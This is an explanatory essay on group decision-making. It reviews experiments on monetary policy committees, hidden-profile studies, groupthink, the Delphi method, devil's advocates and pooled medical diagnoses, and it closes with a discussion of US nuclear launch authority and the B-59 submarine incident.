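Each round began with unemployment at its target of 5 percent, inflation at its target of 2 percent and the interest rate at 7 percent. At some point in the first ten quarters, the shock changed permanently from zero to either +0.3 or −0.3. If the shock rose, unemployment fell, which pushed inflation up. Higher inflation lowered the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation), so unemployment fell further, and inflation kept rising until somebody raised the interest rate. The noise made the shock hard to notice at first, and a student who mistook noise for the shock would change the rate unnecessarily.

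Each quarter's score was 100, minus 10 for every percentage point by which unemployment or inflation missed its target. Each interest rate change took 10 points off one quarter's score, which stopped students from changing the rate constantly. This time they played 40 rounds, alternating between 10 alone and 10 as a group.

| | Urn, alone | Urn, group | Economy, alone | Economy, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
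| Average score | 83.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Wrong colour, or first rate change in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 10.7% | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Average lag after the change | 6.40 draws | 6.60 draws | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |

Groups scored 3.7 percent higher than individuals with the urn and 3.5 percent higher with the economy. Chance would very rarely produce gaps that large in so many rounds, but the differences in lag could have been due to chance. In the economy, groups were also more consistent. The standard deviation of their scores was 4.7, compared with 10.1 for individuals, and that of their lags was 2.75 quarters, compared with 3.50.

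The three-point gain covered more than half the distance between individuals' average score and the limit for ideal play with the urn, which Blinder and Morgan calculated could not average more than 89.25. Part of the gain came from groups making fewer beginners' mistakes. Without the first ten rounds under each arrangement, the gap in urn scores shrinks from 3.7 to 2.3 percent, and the gap in errors shrinks from 5 to 2.9 percentage points.

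Individuals named the right colour 84.3 percent of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of five independent people with that record would be right 97 percent of the time, but the groups were right only 89.3 percent of the time because all five members had watched the same balls. Even someone who knew exactly when the mix changed and then counted seven balls would be right only about 87 percent of the time, since seven balls from a mostly blue urn are sometimes mostly red. Groups did slightly better than that because they could stop early when the draws were clear and continue when they were not. Most of their remaining errors came from misleading draws.

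Groups that decided by majority were about as accurate as groups that had to be unanimous. Majority groups were right 89.2 percent of the time with the urn and scored 88.0 in the economy, compared with 89.5 percent and 88.6 for unanimous groups. Under either rule, once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along at once, so an observer could hardly have told which rule a group was using. The students had no reason to hold out, since they all earned the same score and had seen the same data. The result is therefore weak evidence about panels whose members want different things.

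### How fast a group decides

Blinder and Morgan measured delay in draws and quarters, so their surprising result is that groups needed no more information than individuals before acting. They did not time the discussions but were sure that groups took more minutes. They consider the extra time irrelevant to interest rates, because new economic data arrive over weeks and a meeting can run until the evening without harm. The extra time would matter a great deal to a crew deciding whether to abandon a launch in its last minute.

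Blinder and Morgan suspected that nearly everyone in the urn experiment guessed too soon, though they could not work out the ideal moment to guess. Players lost 1 point for each extra ball they waited for and 60 points for a wrong guess. Groups interpreted the evidence better than individuals but did not wait for more of it. People did learn to wait a little longer over the session, and several students attributed this to playing in a group.

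### What voting adds and what talking adds

A committee might do better because the votes of its better members outweigh those of its worse ones, or because its members learn from each other. Lombardelli and her co-authors, who worked at the Bank of England, tried to separate the two effects with 170 students at the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five. Their simulated economy resembled the Princeton one, but the penalty for mistakes was four times as large. Students played four rounds alone, eight as a committee and four alone again. In committee rounds, everyone entered an interest rate on a separate computer and the program applied the median. Members then saw all five votes, without names. Committees could talk in only half of these rounds.

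Individuals scored 41 on average and committees 68. A mathematical benchmark rule for setting the rate scored 85, so committees closed about three-fifths of the gap between individuals and the rule. About 92 percent of individuals moved the interest rate more than the rule did, compared with 9 percent of committees. In the rounds that Lombardelli and colleagues plotted, only one committee score was below zero, while some individuals scored far below it.

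To measure the contribution of voting, the researchers looked at the middle-ranked player in each committee, whose score leaves out the effect of a few very bad players. In the last four rounds, individuals averaged 51, the middle-ranked players about 55, and the committees 68. On these figures, removing the effect of bad players accounts for about 4 of the 17 points by which committees beat individuals. The researchers credit most of the rest to members learning from one another and pooling their judgment.

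This probably understates the effect of voting. Suppose that each of five members chooses badly in one quarter out of five, each in a different quarter. Every member, including the middle-ranked one, is wrong 20 percent of the time, yet the median vote is never wrong. Some of the 13 points that the researchers attribute to learning may therefore come from the median vote cancelling out individual mistakes. The experiment did not include a committee whose members could not see one another's votes, which would have shown how much.

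Discussion did not improve the committees' scores. Those that could talk scored 67 and silent ones 69, a difference that chance could easily produce. Earlier trials with Bank of England staff had a different result, and the researchers noticed that the students' discussions varied in quality. Some groups talked only about which rate to choose, while others tried to work out how the economy behaved. Members who see each other's votes every quarter may also have little left to discuss, especially when none of them has information that the rest lack. The experiment gives some support for collecting separate votes before a discussion, but it doesn't show what discussion would add among people who know different things.

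Committees also scored slightly higher than their best member had alone, 68 against 65. When the researchers chose the best member using only the last four rounds, that person did as well as the committee. In principle, an organisation that could identify its best decision-maker could save the other four members' time. Lombardelli and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably identify that person in advance.

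### Do groups need a leader, and how large should they be?

Every real monetary policy committee has a chair, but the early experiments had none. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2007) ran their simulated economy again with 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley. They held 42 sessions with groups of four or eight, and about half the groups had a leader. The leader was the member who had scored highest alone, beating the others by nearly 11 points on average. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double.

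Groups again beat individuals, by 86.6 to 81.1, and again needed no more information before acting. The leaders made no difference. After adjusting for members' ability, groups with a leader scored 0.16 points lower than groups without one, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a benefit much above 1.3 points. Members' average ability predicted a group's score much better than the leader's ability did.

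Blinder and Morgan give several reasons to be cautious about their result. Ties were rare, so the casting vote seldom mattered. Some groups without an official leader may have had an informal one. There were no disagreements about the goal and no crises, the situations in which a leader might matter most. The students had only 90 minutes together, hardly long enough to earn one another's trust. The result is good evidence that putting the most skilled person in charge of a small group does not by itself improve its answers, but weak evidence about chairs who know how to draw out a reluctant colleague.

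Groups of eight outscored groups of four by 2.3 points, but much of that was because the larger groups happened to have stronger members. The gap fell to 1.3 points after adjusting for average ability, and to 1.0, which chance could explain, after also adjusting for the best member's ability. Going from four people to eight mattered far less than going from one to four, as expected from the variance formula. Any advantage the larger groups had seems to come from patience, since they changed the interest rate slightly less often.

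### Inflation under committees of different sizes

Berger and Nitsch looked for the same effects in real economies by comparing the size of the decision-making body at 33 central banks from 1960 to 2006 with inflation in the following year. Inflation was lowest with committees of about five to nine members. In one set of estimates, going from one person to five lowered inflation by about two percentage points, from an average of 8 percent. The benefit disappeared by ten members, and larger committees did worse than one person.

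The exact figures are uncertain. The best committee size was five or nine depending on the statistical method, and an earlier draft, *Too many Cooks?* (2008), gave seven to ten. Few banks in the data had a single decision-maker, so the estimate for one person depends heavily on the curve that Berger and Nitsch fitted to committees. Some classifications are also questionable. Berger and Nitsch describe the British reform as taking the decision away from the governor, whereas Lombardelli and colleagues say it had belonged to the Chancellor. Governments also tend to redesign a central bank when they are changing other economic policies. The researchers adjusted for several of these changes, such as the bank's independence, but cannot have accounted for them all.

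*Monetary policy committee size and inflation volatility* (Erhart, Lehment and Vasquez Paz, 2010) compared how much inflation swung around its trend in 75 countries between 2000 and 2005. Inflation swung more where the central bank had fewer than five decision-makers than where it had five, and having more than five brought no further reduction. Having fewer than five was estimated to raise a country's standard deviation of inflation from 1 percentage point to about 1.9. But Berger and Nitsch note that only eight of the 75 countries in an earlier version of the study had fewer than five members, and most of those eight countries were small.

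Erhart and colleagues tested directly whether having a single decision-maker mattered and found no significant effect. In New Zealand, where the governor then decided alone, inflation had a standard deviation of 0.50 points, the same as in the United States and almost the same as in Britain (0.49). In Israel, which also had a single decision-maker, it was 1.21. Two countries are too few to prove much, but New Zealand shows that a single governor with a clear target and good staff can keep inflation as steady as a committee does.

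These studies are moderate evidence that committees of five to nine members do better than much larger ones. They do not show that a committee does better than one person, and the laboratory results are much stronger evidence on that question.

### Why give members a vote if the chair always wins?

Chairs of real committees are far more powerful than the Berkeley leaders were. Blinder called the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, "autocratically collegial" under Alan Greenspan, its chairman from 1987 to 2006. Greenspan never lost a vote. By one statistical estimate, the views of an earlier chairman, Arthur Burns, counted about as much as those of all the other members combined.

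In *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance*, Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011) counted how often members at three other central banks voted against the decision and how often the chair lost the vote.

| Committee | Period | Meetings | Meetings with dissent | Chair outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | June 1997 to May 2010 | 157 | 93 (59%) | 2 |
| Bank of Japan | March 1998 to April 2010 | 201 | 97 (48%) | 0 |
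| Sweden's Riksbank | January 1999 to April 2010 | 98 | 33 (34%) | 0 |

Members disagreed often, and the chair almost always won. The voting record is consistent with the chair dictating the result, but equally consistent with the chair working out what a majority will accept and proposing that, in which case the members influence the decision before anyone votes.

The second possibility is the basis of Claussen's argument for giving members a vote. If a chair weighed other people's advice correctly, an advisory panel would do as well as a voting committee. But people tend to be overconfident about the accuracy of their own judgments. Suppose the chair and the staff each estimate the right interest rate, with independent errors of equal variance. Weighting the two estimates equally halves the variance, but a chair who gives 90 percent of the weight to his or her own estimate cuts it by only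 18 percent.

Advisers cannot block an extreme proposal, but voting members can, and a chair who knows this will moderate the proposal in advance. Claussen and colleagues therefore see the committee mainly as insurance against one person's extreme decisions, and only secondarily as a way of pooling information. They also find a reason to let the chair make the proposals, since the chair usually has the best access to the staff's work and equal votes would give that knowledge too little weight.

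Their argument is a mathematical model, and they knew of no study that had tested central bankers for overconfidence. In a survey, members of the Riksbank's board reported that colleagues had little influence on their judgments, which fits the model. They also cite Romer and Romer (2008), which found that members of the US committee added nothing to the accuracy of their staff's forecasts. This casts doubt on the alternative view that committees exist to pool information. The experiments also support the insurance idea, because individual scores varied widely and the London committees' greatest advantage was that they almost never had a disastrous round.

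### When members know that the public will read their words

For years the US committee recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and members believed the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and then those of future meetings, with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares how members spoke before and after they knew the public would read their words.

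Economists expect two effects when a committee's discussions become public. Members may prepare better because outsiders will judge their competence, but they may also avoid unusual opinions for fear of looking foolish. Greenspan warned Congress of the second effect, predicting "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if members could not float half-formed ideas in private.

The researchers studied meetings from 1989 to 1997, following the 19 members who were serving in 1993. Each meeting has a discussion of the economy, for which members prepare over several weeks, and then a discussion of policy, which opens with the chair's view. In the policy discussion, each member used about 30 percent more words after the change but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. Members also quoted 45 percent more figures in the policy discussion and 53 percent more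 in the economic one, in effect reading out prepared remarks.

These averages have a weakness, because the economy and the editing of the transcripts also changed in those years. After 1993, staff lightly tidied the transcripts, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Publicity should affect newer members more, because they have more of a reputation to build, while the economy and the editing affect everyone alike.

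Both expected effects appeared. In the economic discussion, newer members used more figures and covered more topics. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent. The researchers measured how much each member's topics carried over into what colleagues discussed later. By this measure, newer members became more influential after the change, especially over Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

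The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion. A member can set the topic of a conversation without improving the decision, and nobody has shown that US interest rates were better or worse after 1993. The more practical finding is that publicity improved the part of the meeting in which members report what they know, but made them more timid in the part in which they have to challenge the chair. An organisation could publish each member's evidence and keep the debate private for some years, although a five-year delay did not stop the newer members from becoming more careful.

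### From interest rates to choices that cannot be undone

Mistakes in setting interest rates are easier to correct than mistakes in a launch or a drug approval. The US committee meets eight times a year and can correct a bad decision at the next meeting. The students in the simulated economy could do the same a quarter later. Their average score therefore reflects both the quality of their first judgment and their skill at correcting it, but only the first judgment matters much when a decision is irreversible.

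The urn experiment is a closer match because a guess ended the round. A wrong guess carried a large penalty and another look a small one, so the students faced the choice between acting and waiting that makes option value important. Groups made about a third fewer wrong guesses than individuals over the whole experiment, and about a fifth fewer if the gap among practised players applies to the overall error rate. These are the most relevant figures in the research on central banking, though they come from a student game with coloured balls.

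Five experts would probably gain less from working together than five undergraduates did in these experiments. In both London and Berkeley, weaker players gained most from joining a group. At Princeton and Berkeley, each extra point in the members' average solo score added only about 0.4 points to the group's score, so groups with better members had a smaller advantage. Some of this pattern, though probably not all of it, is a statistical effect, because people who did badly at first were partly unlucky and would have improved anyway.

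The groups probably also did better because they shared a goal. The instructions set the value of one wrong guess at 60 draws, so everyone in the laboratory agreed on it, whereas members of a real panel may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. All the students also saw the same data, which had the opposite effect, because a group could gain only by interpreting it better. A panel of engineers, doctors and lawyers has more to gain because its members start with different evidence.

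## Why do panels miss what their members know, and which procedures help?

A panel benefits from its members' different evidence only if they share it. In experiments since the 1980s, groups have mostly talked about what everyone already knew.

### The hidden profile

Suppose three people must decide whether to launch a product. There are seven reasons to delay and four to launch, all equally strong.

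| | Reasons to delay | Reasons to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three members | 1 | 4 |
| Known only to the first member | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to the second member | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to the third member | 2 | 0 |
| What each member sees alone | 3 | 4 |
| What the panel knows together | 7 | 4 |

If every panel member knows the same four reasons to launch but a different set of three reasons to delay, they would all vote to launch. If they listed everything they knew, they would have seven reasons to delay and four to launch. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best option becomes clear only when members pool their private facts.

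The numbers come from an example in Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, which also reports the first experiment of this kind. Groups of four university students chose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In some groups, every member read everything, while in the others each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. The students wrote down their preferences privately, handed back the descriptions, listed what they remembered and discussed the candidates until they agreed.

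When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of the 18 groups chose A. Only the distribution of facts differed in the other 38 groups, where the same facts were divided among the members, and 18 percent chose A. Discussion itself uncovered almost nothing, since all seven successful groups with divided information happened to include at least two members who preferred A before anyone spoke.

The result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). Paying groups to choose well doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel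 and Arkes paid groups for choosing the best option, and the groups found it less often than they would have by guessing.

Experience doesn't help much either. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) asked 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations to choose a manager in groups of three, using a hidden profile. Eight other board members had seen the complete profiles beforehand, and all of them picked the best candidate. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision picked that candidate. The groups were fairly confident and satisfied, but their confidence was not significantly related to whether they were right.

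### Why private facts stay private

Panels miss what their members know partly because of probability. If each member who knows a fact independently mentions it with probability p, the chance that a fact known to n people comes up is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.4, a fact that all three know comes up 78 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a fact that only one knows. In the launch example, a member needs to hear at least two of the other members' four private reasons before she has more reasons to delay than to launch. That happens only 52 percent of the time, even if she weighs everything fairly.

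Panel members may well not share what only they know. People tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and they are slow to give up a first judgment when others contradict it. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, counted what 3-person groups said while choosing among four job candidates. The groups mentioned 79 percent of the facts that everyone knew and 55 percent of those that only one member knew, and they repeated the common facts more often. One group whose members all preferred the same candidate at the start only compared preferences and mentioned no facts.

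Talking more is therefore a poor remedy. The British magazine The Psychologist describes a meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, in which groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only one member had. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that decision quality depended only on how much of this information a group discussed.

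### Speaking order, rank and shared blame

The order in which members speak can also keep facts hidden. Suppose the three reviewers from the earlier calculations announce their verdicts in turn without giving reasons, and a false approval is 10 times as bad as a false rejection. Approving then makes sense if the odds that an item is safe are better than 10:1. The first reviewer finds nothing wrong, which raises the odds from 19:1 to 85.5:1, and she approves. The second finds a fault, which lowers the odds to 10.7:1, but he still approves. The third knows that he would have approved either way, so she learns nothing from his vote and approves whatever she has found.

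If everyone reasons this way, the majority approves 23.2 percent of unsafe items, compared with 10.4 percent when the reviewers vote separately and 20 percent when one reviewer decides alone. None of the reviewers is timid or careless, and the panel would learn of the fault if the second reviewer said what he saw.

Rank adds to the problem, according to experiments reviewed in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998). Flowers (1977) and Fodor and Smith (1982) gave each group member facts that the others lacked, and groups mentioned fewer facts when the leader was directive or had a strong need for power. In Leana's 1985 experiment, groups tended to go along with a solution that a directive leader stated early, but members agreed with it less in private. Leaders in the Berkeley interest-rate experiment did not harm their groups in this way, perhaps because nobody had told them to push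 a view and all the members saw the same data.

Finally, diffusion of responsibility, once proposed as the cause of the risky shift, may also make panel members careless, since each can assume that someone else has checked. If the three reviewers relax until each misses 40 percent of unsafe items instead of 20, a majority of them approves 35 percent of those items, compared with 20 percent for one careful reviewer working alone. The majority panel becomes worse than one careful reviewer once each member misses more than about 29 percent. If approval required all three to agree, the same relaxed reviewers would approve only 6.4 percent, so a unanimity rule protects against this carelessness better than majority rule does.

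Making people answerable for a decision seems to help. In a 1991 experiment, Kroon and colleagues had groups play prison administrators dealing with a riot, and told some members that they would have to account for the decision, individually or as a group. Esser reports that the accountable groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, took fewer risks and made better decisions. The effects were strongest when members were individually accountable. A second experiment in 1992 found similar effects on how men shared influence but not on how women did, so the benefit may not be general.

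### Groupthink as a hypothesis

The best-known explanation of why groups fail is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in the early 1970s. He compared four American policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, with two successes. He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to want agreement more than a realistic view of the options, especially when the group is cut off from outsiders, has no methodical procedure and has a leader who promotes a favourite option. They then keep their doubts to themselves and pressure anyone who dissents.

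Later tests support some of Janis's explanation. He thought close ties were the most important cause, but a meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relation between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. In Leana's experiment, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than others did. Esser found much more consistent evidence that directive leaders do harm, and some evidence that poor procedures do. Tetlock and colleagues' 1992 analysis of ten historical cases also pointed to faults of structure and procedure, with only a weak link to cohesion.

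Historical cases are weak evidence for groupthink theory as a whole. Researchers usually know how a decision turned out before they look for symptoms, and people judge a decision more harshly when they know it failed, as in the bypass-surgery experiment. Most studies examined the same few disasters. The symptoms are also hard to measure. On one commercial questionnaire, the scales for the separate symptoms had reliabilities from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, concluded that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

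The useful part of the theory is its modest advice that a leader who wants to hear what the panel knows should speak last and not campaign for an option. A leader can do both without making the panel less close-knit.

### Writing things down first

Collecting private judgments before a discussion protects them from the influence of early speakers and senior members, but it doesn't reveal hidden facts by itself. The students in the 1985 experiment and the Dutch board members all wrote down a preference before they talked, and most groups still chose badly. In the launch example, all three members would privately write "launch".

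Members therefore need to write down their evidence as well as their verdict, and the whole panel has to see that evidence. In the 1985 experiment, members listed the facts they remembered, but the researchers kept the lists. Letting people keep their notes may also help. The Dutch board members had to work from memory. In the experiment by Sharika and colleagues, members could use their own notes, and they knew that there was a best candidate and that every attribute counted equally. Of the 44 groups analysed, 23 found the best candidate. The tasks differed and neither study varied the use of notes, so the comparison only suggests that notes help, but giving a panel its documents takes little effort.

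### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with several rounds of anonymous estimates. An organiser collects an estimate from each expert, sends everyone a summary, often with the experts' reasons, and asks them to revise. After two or three rounds, the median or mean of the last estimates becomes the group's answer. Because the experts answer anonymously and at the same time, rank and speaking order don't affect the estimates.

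*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the method. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate first estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and many of the experiments asked students general knowledge questions.

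The summary matters most when members hold different facts. If the organiser in the launch example sent back only the verdicts, all three members would learn that the others agreed with them and become more confident in the wrong answer. If the summary listed the members' reasons, they would see all seven reasons to delay.

### Assigned critics and genuine dissent

Many organisations ask someone to argue against the favoured option, a role known as devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation someone should receive. Each learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. In some versions, another person argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because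 the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases, and the researchers had written them in advance.

Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), found that a genuine dissenter led people to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. But these experiments measured what individuals thought and proposed, which may differ from what a group decides.

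Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested group decisions directly, using 135 groups of three, and arranged them according to what the members already preferred.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

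Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong at the start, though these groups still failed three times out of four. Groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent. Whether one member dissented or all three disagreed made no difference to the success rate. In the 1985 experiment, giving members conflicting information to create disagreement had no benefit, but this method was less direct because it did not control what each member preferred.

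Assigned advocates have a weaker record on hidden profiles. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues gave each group member an option to represent. The groups discussed more information but, according to Coffeng and colleagues, did not make better decisions. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with devil's advocates made better decisions than groups using free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. It notes that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

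An organisation can ask candidates for their views before appointing them to a panel, and make sure that at least one member seriously doubts the proposal. Assigning someone who agrees with the rest of the panel to argue against the proposal is a poor substitute.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein adapt the advice to judge the parts before the whole for panels. Members score each question separately and discuss the overall verdict only when all the scores are in. A launch panel might score the test results, the likely harm from a failure and the means of reversing it. This should stop a strong first impression from influencing every later judgment.

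The best evidence on which procedures help comes from hiring. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score each answer separately. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimate the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Employers can check those ratings against hundreds of careers, but nobody has a comparable record for rare, irreversible choices.

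A similar idea didn't help the Dutch board members. Half the groups used a discussion procedure, either assigned advocates or a sheet for marking each candidate as good or bad on ten competencies. Of these groups, 14 percent chose the best candidate, compared with 24 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups with a procedure were more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons. Only eight groups used the sheet, and they filled it in together and from memory, whereas Kahneman and his co-authors want members to score separately. The result is a warning against relying on a form, but it doesn't test the full method.

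### Pooling diagnoses without a meeting

When several doctors examine the same X-ray, they have the same evidence and differ only in how they read it, so a clinic can skip the discussion and count their separate verdicts. Kurvers and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, simulated this using more than 20,000 real diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. The combined verdict was more accurate than the best doctor in the group when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much.

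A majority vote can be more or less accurate than the panel's best member. If three independent doctors are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 90 percent of the time. If one is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 65 percent, the majority is right only 83 percent of the time, and the clinic should ask the best doctor instead. The clinic needs the doctors' past results to know which case it is in.

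Pooling verdicts fails when each person holds different facts. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. All three would vote guilty, and giving more weight to the more confident votes would not change the verdict. They can discover only by talking that the evidence favours the suspect, with three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones.

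Whether panel members talk honestly depends partly on what they want. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compared groups on hidden-profile tasks with information markets, in which people trade on what they know. Groups did better unless members had conflicts of interest, in which case markets did better. Participants trusted the groups more than the markets to uncover the hidden facts.

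## What happened where a choice could not be undone?

Laboratory groups that choose badly lose points or a little money. A president cannot recall a missile, and NASA could not bring back the crew of a lost shuttle. A drug regulator can withdraw a drug, but that does not help patients the drug has already harmed. These fields divide responsibility for the decision in different ways.

| Decision | Who has the final say | What it takes to go ahead |
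|---|---|---|
| Ordering nuclear use (US) | The president | The president's order |
| Firing a land-based missile | Launch crews of two | A valid order, and both officers in at least two of five crews |
| Launching a shuttle in 1986 | The head of NASA's spaceflight office | Approval at four levels of review, starting with the contractors |
| Approving a drug (US) | Officials at the drug regulator | The officials' approval, sometimes after outside experts vote |

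### Who can order a nuclear strike

The U.S. president may ask for advice before ordering a nuclear launch but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). The United States is replacing much of the warning and communications network behind such orders, but the network's purpose is still to support the president's authority, according to the service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

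The rule that only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to August 1945, when the army was preparing a third atomic bomb and its chief of staff wrote that nobody was to use it without the president's express authority. President Truman said in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The bombs had no locks then, so anyone who held one could set it off. Giving the decision to one named person is a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, which is the higher risk that someone will act wrongly when any one of several people can act alone.

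In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. An American law of 1946 ended that arrangement, and later presidents promised only to consult allies if time allowed.

Presidents also loosened the rule to allow a faster response. By 1959 Eisenhower had authorised certain commanders to answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. In 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a commander facing a substantial Russian action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. President Johnson cut back these advance permissions in 1968, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992, by which time better warning and communications had made them less necessary.

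The crews who carry out the order follow a stricter rule. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Both members of a crew must turn their keys together to cast one vote, and a launch takes two votes. An unauthorised launch would therefore need at least four people, as well as the codes that arrive with a real order.

The same rule makes refusal ineffective. If each officer independently had a one-in-five chance of refusing, both members of a crew would turn their keys 64 percent of the time, and at least two of the five crews would do so 94 percent of the time. The crews also cannot check the president's judgment, because they sit underground and do not know why the order came. The two-person rule therefore protects against a rogue officer but does almost nothing to stop a mistaken order from the president.

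The remaining check is the senior officers who receive the order, who must refuse it if it is illegal. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that they would ask questions if a president called without warning. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, worries less about a president who suddenly decides to start a war than about one who behaves erratically during a war, when almost any order is easier to justify.

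### The submarine B-59

The best-known case of a second person preventing a nuclear launch took place on the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American warships were trying to force the submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought he was under attack and called for the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board and calmed him down.

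In the usual account, three officers had to agree and Arkhipov refused. Peace News, a campaign newspaper, states the three-officer rule as fact. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the same version but calls the exact details controversial. The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* says the other three submarines needed only two officers to agree.

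The evidence for the three-officer rule is thin. The National Security Archive (2022), a private body that collects declassified documents, published Arkhipov's only known public statement about the incident. He spoke of what a captain might have done in war but did not mention his own role or any need for consent. The archive's own account doesn't mention the rule either, although Svetlana Savranskaya, who researched the incident there, has said that two other officers would have had to confirm the order.

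Witnesses also differ on when the danger came. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team, recalled that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and the political officer while the submarine was still submerged, then decided to surface. Others place the crisis after it surfaced, when an American plane flew over, firing its guns. Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. Peace News notes that both accounts may be true.

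In the second account nobody voted. Arkhipov stopped the launch because he could see something the captain had missed and a blocked stairway gave him a few seconds. The case is good evidence that a second person with separate information can correct a disastrous mistake, but it does little to support a three-signature rule, which may not have existed.

### Should a second person have to agree?

The case for a second decider is based on how little time the president has. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes perhaps half that. Warning and launching take up part of that time, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War.

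Officials have tried to add informal checks. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him about any nuclear order in the last days of President Trump's first term. Neither man had the legal power to stop an order.

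The main argument against a second decider is that it could weaken deterrence. An enemy must believe that the United States would respond, but if two people had to agree, an attack might kill one of them, or they might disagree until it was too late. Knight-Boyle adds that giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief would probably be unconstitutional. A defence secretary appointed by the president might also be a weak check, but appointees do not always go along. Schlesinger and Milley both worried about the presidents who had appointed them.

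Speed is a reason to let the president decide alone only when missiles are already on their way. If the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, there is usually time to consult others. A bill reintroduced in January 2025 would require Congress to approve a first strike. The law scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts propose that, except under enemy attack, the defence secretary should have to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general should have to certify that it is legal. Officials might still have to argue in a crisis about whether an attack had begun.

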